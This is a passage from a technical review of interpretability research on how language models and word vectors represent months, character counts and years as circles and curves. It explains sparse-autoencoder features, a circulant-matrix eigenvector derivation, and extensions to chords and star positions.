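Dictionary features also led researchers to a quantity they had failed to guess. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has used since the last line break, although it receives tokens rather than characters. In their main example, the line limit is 50 characters and 42 are already taken, so "aluminum" does not fit.

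The researchers first tried probes and activation patching alone, to test whether they needed features at all, and made little progress. They say in hindsight that they trained the probes on the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

The researchers then used a dictionary of ten million features, from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to graph how the active features influenced one another on the example. Two features were active on its last word. One responded when the line was 35 to 55 characters long, and the other when it was 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers sorted each feature's activity by character count and found ten features with smooth, overlapping ranges. Usually two were active at once, which suggested that the features divided up a continuous curve.

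The researchers used the dictionary to identify the right quantity, then used labels to average the activations for each count and obtain the curve in six dimensions. A linear probe for the count scored an $R^2$ of 0.985, so anyone who had guessed the quantity could easily have found it without a dictionary. But that score alone would have suggested a straight line, and the researchers inferred a curve from the overlapping features.

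Earlier findings helped here too. Gurnee had co-authored the 2024 search, and the paper compares the ten features to curve detectors and to place cells, which are neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location.

The researchers also tested the curve causally by replacing the count information in the six dimensions with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

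This is the best evidence that a dictionary can help where guessing fails, but it is one team's account of its own work. Other people with other probes might have guessed the right quantity sooner. Gurnee and colleagues are restrained about the method, calling features an "unsupervised entry point" and saying that splitting a model into so many small pieces imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand it. Describing the curve directly avoids much of this complexity, but it takes researchers a lot of time and works best when they already know which quantity varies along the curve.

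Knowing the quantity does not guarantee choosing the right shape either. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to character-count activations in a different model. The helix fit reasonably well for counts from 20 to 150 ($R^2$ = 0.69) but poorly for counts from 20 to 300 ($R^2$ = 0.18).

### Dictionaries designed for circles

If clustering is necessary only because each latent is a single direction, a dictionary of planes or other small subspaces might capture a whole circle in one unit. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) built such a dictionary in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each unit is a group of several directions. Training limits how many groups can be active at once, so an active group can use all its directions without counting further toward the limit.

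They prove that an ordinary dictionary needs ever more latents to reproduce a continuous circle more accurately if only one can be active at a time. To stay within a tenth of the radius at every point takes 32 latents with non-negative strengths, and to stay within a hundredth takes 315. (Seven separate weekdays need only seven, so the argument matters less for them than for a quantity that varies continuously.)

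From the 2024 search's autoencoder for layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to month names. The 12 that contributed most supplied only 28 per cent of the activity on those names. In the new dictionary they selected eight groups, and two of these supplied 67 per cent of it. Within the strongest group, the averages for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order.

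The experimenters located these groups by their response to month names, so the result shows that one unit can hold the ring, but not that someone would have found it from the dictionary alone. Their steering tests also don't show whether the model uses the ring. Removing the month group's directions from the activation cut the probability that the next word was a month from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. But these probabilities are totals for all twelve months, and testing the ring would require checking which month the model named.

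The new design also has drawbacks. In GPT-2, replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions preserved 98.7 per cent of the model's performance, compared with 99.6 or 99.7 per cent for three ordinary designs. One of its groups in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons together, so a person would still have to separate the cycles inside it.

### Rediscovery or discovery

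The argument for calling the calendar circles a rediscovery is that the researchers could have found them without clustering. They had already seen circles in networks that add modulo a fixed number, and weeks and months are the most familiar examples of such cycles. A PCA plot of the seven day names would have been enough, and the months form a ring even in static word vectors. The researchers looked at about 2,500 clusters in two models and found much the same series that someone with modular addition in mind would have tried first.

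The clustering arguably made a discovery, because nobody appears to have looked for the calendar cycles before. It was given neither calendar words nor their order, and it isolated both cycles in two different models. The character counts also show that dictionary features can point to a quantity that researchers had been unable to guess.

On balance, the researchers already had circles in mind, and they used the clustering to find which words formed them. The weekday and month circles are a real discovery about language models, though finding them did not strictly require a dictionary. Mendel's larger claim remains undecided. The method's clearest successes were two familiar cycles, and it has not yet been shown to find one that nobody expected. Its failure to do so is therefore weak evidence that no such cycles exist.

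## Why word statistics alone produce circles

Any repeating series whose distances depend only on the number of steps splits into circles of several frequencies, but this doesn't determine which circle is largest. Karkada and colleagues explained the largest circle by the fact that nearby months appear together in text more often than distant ones. They proved that this tendency is enough to arrange the months around a circle in calendar order, even in plain word vectors, which involve no arithmetic task and no dictionary of latents.

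### From pair counts to coordinates

Karkada and colleagues work with a close relative of PMI, the measure of co-occurrence behind word2vec and GloVe. Their table has one entry for each pair of words $i$ and $j$:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

The probabilities are the same as in the formula for PMI. The entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts. If they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, the entry is 1.2, close to their PMI of 1.39. For a pair that never occurs together, PMI is minus infinity, but the entry is −2. This finite minimum makes the table easier to approximate.

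An eigenvector of such a table is a pattern, with one number for each word, that keeps its shape when multiplied by the table and changes only in size. The factor by which it changes is its eigenvalue. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training a model like word2vec gives word $i$ the coordinates

$$w_i=\left(\sqrt{|\lambda_1|}\,v_1(i),\ \sqrt{|\lambda_2|}\,v_2(i),\ \dots\right),$$

where $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, each scaled to length 1. A vector of 300 numbers keeps the 300 strongest patterns. If the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, the principal components of the twelve months come straight from the months' own 12 × 12 block.

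### Twelve months worked through

Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, counted the short way round the year. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. In a made-up example, the entry is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every step: 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for months two apart, and so on down to 1/64 for months six apart. December and January are neighbours, so their entry is 0.5. Translation symmetry makes each row of the block the same as the row above it, moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. Such a table is called circulant.

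Write $C(d)$ for the entry at an interval of $d$ months, number the months from January = 0 to December = 11, and try the pattern $v_j=\cos(30^\circ kj)$, a wave that completes $k$ cycles a year. To multiply it by the row for month $j$, take the months $d$ steps before and after $j$ together, since both have the entry $C(d)$. Their two values add up to

$$\cos\big(30^\circ k(j+d)\big)+\cos\big(30^\circ k(j-d)\big)=2\cos(30^\circ kd)\,\cos(30^\circ kj).$$

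Every such pair gives back a multiple of the wave's value at month $j$. The whole row therefore does too, and the multiple is the same for every month:

$$\lambda_k=C(0)+2\sum_{d=1}^{5}C(d)\cos(30^\circ kd)+C(6)\cos(180^\circ k).$$

So the wave is an eigenvector. The same steps work for the sine, with the same eigenvalue, which means that each frequency from 1 to 5 supplies a sine and a cosine of equal strength. The halving example gives these values:

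| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of the variance among the months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same number for every month) | 2.95 | Removed by PCA |
| 1 | 1.98, twice | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98, twice | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61, twice | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42, twice | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36, twice | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33, once | 4% |

The first two principal components of month $j$ are then $0.58\cos(30^\circ j)$ and $0.58\sin(30^\circ j)$, which is a circle in calendar order.

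The slowest wave dominates because it gives neighbouring months similar values, so the large entries near each month reinforce one another. On a fast wave, neighbouring months have opposite signs, so their contributions mostly cancel. If months five apart had the largest entries instead, frequency 5 could dominate, and the ring would run January, June, November, April. In text, neighbouring months tend to have the largest entries, which gives a reason for calendar order that the modular-addition experiments lacked.

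The weaker waves also affect the ring's shape. The strongest of them completes two cycles a year, so in a three-dimensional plot the ring rises and falls twice on its way round. The same kind of bending gives other curves in language models their baseball-seam shape.

### Months in Wikipedia and in Gemma

Karkada and colleagues built the table from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, for the 25,000 most common words, and computed its eigenvectors directly. The entries for pairs of months followed the assumed symmetry well and fell roughly exponentially with the interval between the months, much as in the halving example. The months formed the predicted ring. The team then treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates also traced the predicted curves. Word vectors can thus represent points between the months on a calendar circle, if the text has words for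 those points.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* measures the fit on its much smaller Wikipedia sample. The average entry at each interval accounted for 87 per cent of the variation among the individual month pairs. The median angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees, and the theory predicts 30. Over the first four components, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. But the theory requires the first two eigenvalues to be equal, and they were 2.17 and 1.59, which makes the ring an oval about 17 per cent longer than it is wide.

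Karkada and colleagues also took activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, at the last word of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months again formed a ring, and the similarities between their activations resembled the predicted ones. The researchers suggest this may be because language models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated patterns, and they cite studies in which this happens.

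This is good evidence that word statistics are sufficient for such a circle, but weaker evidence that they produced the one in Gemma. The researchers didn't run the direct test, which would be to train a language model on text with altered statistics for the months. Their account does fit one awkward result from 2024, that GPT-2 has calendar circles but can't do calendar arithmetic. If the circles come from ordinary text, a model will acquire them whether or not it can calculate with them.

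The experiments don't cover days of the week. The same proof would imply a circle for them if how often two days co-occur depends only on how many days apart they are, but the difference between workdays and weekends could break this symmetry.

### Loops from series that do not repeat

In the twelve decades from the 1900s to the 2010s, the first and last are eleven steps apart, so the same halving rule makes their entry 1/2048 rather than 0.5. The rows no longer wrap around, so the proof for the months fails.

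Karkada and colleagues show that for a long series with an exponential decline, the principal components are still sines and cosines (some with a constant subtracted), but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. In the twelve-decade example, the first component covers about three-quarters of a sine wave and separates early decades from late ones. The second covers slightly more than one full cosine wave and separates the middle decades from both ends. Plotting the two components against each other puts the decades in order along a 272-degree arc around the centre. The arc looks like a ring with an 88-degree gap between the 1900s and the 2010s, even though nothing in the table connects the two ends of the series into a loop.

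The "circle" of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 is probably a curve of this kind. Karkada and colleagues found similar open loops for the years 1700 to 2020, both in Wikipedia vectors and in Gemma, and the shape stayed much the same whichever start and end years they chose. A real cycle would close after one period, wherever the plot began. Evidence that a model treats the century as a cycle would have to show that 1900 is about as close to 1999 as 1998 is, measured across all dimensions.

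Gemma's activations for years do repeat in one way that is unrelated to history. The model reads a year one digit at a time, so years that end in the same two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations.

The same algebra applies to GPT-2's position vectors, although Karkada and colleagues don't discuss them. It requires only that the similarity of two vectors depends on the distance between their items. This is why PCA tends to produce waves from any smooth sequence, whether or not it repeats. The repeated turns of the helix are harder to explain. If similarity only fell with distance, the strongest components would be the slowest waves, with no more than about one cycle over all 1,024 positions. Faster waves can dominate only if similarity rises and falls repeatedly with distance. Lukas Finnveden had noticed this pattern in the full vectors, but the theory doesn't explain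 why it occurs.

### Why a linear probe can read a date or a map

A linear probe can recover a year from vectors that trace a curve if their components are waves, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. In the twelve-decade example, a probe using only the first component predicts the decade with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and one using the first three reaches 0.97. A closed ring is harder to fit because the prediction has to jump from the last item back to the first.

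Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the error for that harder case. For a long cycle, a probe that has every wave up to frequency $R$ misses at most about $6/(\pi^2R)$ of the variation. With ten frequencies, or about 20 components, this is 6 per cent. A map has two coordinates and needs many more waves, so for the same guarantee their formula requires about 360 components. (Real probes may need fewer, since this is only an upper limit.)

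They tested the idea on the years 1900 to 2020, fitting a probe to 60 random years and testing it on the rest. The error on the fitted years fell as predicted when they added components. The error on the unseen years rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, because the probe could then fit the 60 years perfectly without capturing much that applied to the others. A penalty on large weights, like the one Gurnee and Tegmark used in their probes of Llama-2, removed this spike.

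For places, they used the 48 contiguous American states. The states are unevenly spaced, so they had no formula for the waves and computed them numerically from a made-up table in which similarity declined with distance on the map. The strongest components varied slowly across the country in that table, in Wikipedia vectors, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma. They had to leave out Gemma's first component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The comparison is qualitative, and they chose the made-up table's two settings by eye. Still, it gives a plausible reason why Barenholtz could read latitude and longitude from GloVe and word2vec. If text mentions nearby places together, a model can develop decodable coordinates without a map.

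### Removing the months from each other's statistics

The months form a circle even when the 144 entries relating one month to another are erased. Karkada and colleagues replaced every count between two months with the number expected by chance, which set all of those entries to zero, and then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest of the table. The months still appeared in the right order around the circle, and the similarities between their vectors came close to the erased entries.

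The months form a ring because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. December and January therefore have similar relations to thousands of other words, and vectors with limited dimensions have to represent the months through these shared patterns. If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the zeros as well, and the ring should largely disappear.

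To check this, they cut the table down to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still with no information about pairs of months, and recovered the circle. Using the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, left the months out of order, while using the hundred most seasonal words reconstructed the circle very well.

The researchers chose the seasonal words by scoring each word's association with the months, weighted by the months' place in the year. Random words also helped, but more slowly, so information about the calendar is spread widely over the vocabulary. The researchers also edited the table rather than the text. Deleting whole passages that name two months would be a harsher test, because it would also change the months' counts with other words.

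Their mathematical version gives every seasonal word $i$ a favoured time of year $t_i$, and makes its probability at time $t$

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big],$$

where $g$ is highest when $t=t_i$ and falls away on both sides. If two words have nothing else in common, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,\big[1+K(t_i-t_j)\big],$$

where the function $K$ follows from $g$. Co-occurrence then depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. What was an assumption about months becomes a consequence of something simpler, that the words share a season. With $N$ evenly spread seasonal words, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$, while the deleted block stays at 144 entries. The more seasonal words there are, the less the deletion matters.

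Korchinski and colleagues had explained a similar result for analogies. The parallelogram formed by "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" remains when researchers remove the co-occurrences between the words in the analogy, because many other words also reflect the same attributes. The two accounts are compatible. Karkada and colleagues show that in a model whose words have both a season and a set of yes-or-no attributes, the circle and the parallelograms occupy separate directions.

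### Where the assumptions fail

The theory fails most clearly on "May". The word is also a verb with no season, and that use pulls the month out of the ring in word vectors, so Karkada and colleagues excluded it when choosing the principal components. The smaller study, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, kept only the occurrences that looked like the month, and its average match rose from 0.90 to 0.96. In Gemma, May is out of place at every layer when the input is the bare word, but when "The month of the year is" comes before it, the distortion fades as the activations pass through the layers. The theory doesn't explain this correction because it deals with one fixed vector per word.

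Wikipedia also covers history unevenly. It has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve of years has kinks at both, because heavy coverage of a period breaks the rule that only the interval between years matters.

The entries in the table that pair a month with itself also don't fit the exponential decline that describes the other entries. Karkada and colleagues argue that this is harmless, because changing all twelve of these entries by the same amount shifts every eigenvalue equally and doesn't change their order. They are right about the order, but the change does affect how much the circle stands out. In the halving example, raising these entries from 1 to 2 cuts the calendar circle's share of the variance from 44 to 30 per cent.

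The basic version of the theory also assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, but about half of those in the Wikipedia table are. Word vectors preserve the size of each eigenvalue but not its sign, so they describe a slightly different table from the measured one. The researchers found that this second table has nearly the same symmetry and extended the proof to cover it. Their predictions match the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not the overall scale.

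### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Saxe and colleagues, whom Karkada and colleagues cite, had already linked periodic data to a circle in 2019, using a linear network (one that computes only weighted sums). Researchers did not yet know that ordinary text has the necessary structure. Karkada and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which Prieto and colleagues found cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia. In that study, nonlinear autoencoders learned circular representations by approximating PCA.

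*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026) extends the result from steps around a cycle to any group of symmetries. It proves that if a group's operations leave the table unchanged, the word vectors consist of entries from that group's basic representations, which are the matrices Chughtai and colleagues looked for in networks trained on group operations. For a cycle, the entries are sines and cosines.

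Its musical example shows that co-occurrence counts determine the order around a ring. The researchers counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. They then assumed that the counts stay the same under transposition, which moves every chord by the same interval, and under inversion, which mirrors the notes and swaps major and minor. This cut the table to 19 independent numbers, which still accounted for 82 per cent of its variation. The strongest plane had frequency 5, so neighbours on the ring were a fifth (seven semitones) apart rather than one semitone, an arrangement known as the circle of fifths. Chords a fifth apart tend to occur close together in this music, just as neighbouring months do in prose. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same ring.

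The other new example is a sphere. A separate group had found that language models asked about the night sky arrange 188 stars and constellations by their positions on it. The theory predicts further components, called spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of faster waves. They appeared in the expected order in five of seven models. The researchers also looked for the sphere in word counts from four old observing guides, which total 131,000 words. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled names. This is the weakest of the three cases, because the researchers had picked the four guides from 24 astronomy books for word counts that correlated with positions in the sky. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, that correlation was only 0.01. The symmetry has to be present in the text, and the researchers accept that many families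 of words will have none.

The proof for months relies on old results. Levy and Goldberg connected word2vec to the PMI table in 2014, and it is standard mathematics that waves are the eigenvectors of a circulant table. Someone could therefore have predicted the circle of months ten years before the clustering found it. But the proof itself came almost two years after the clustering, so it shows only that older word vectors could have contained the circle, not that anyone had reported one.
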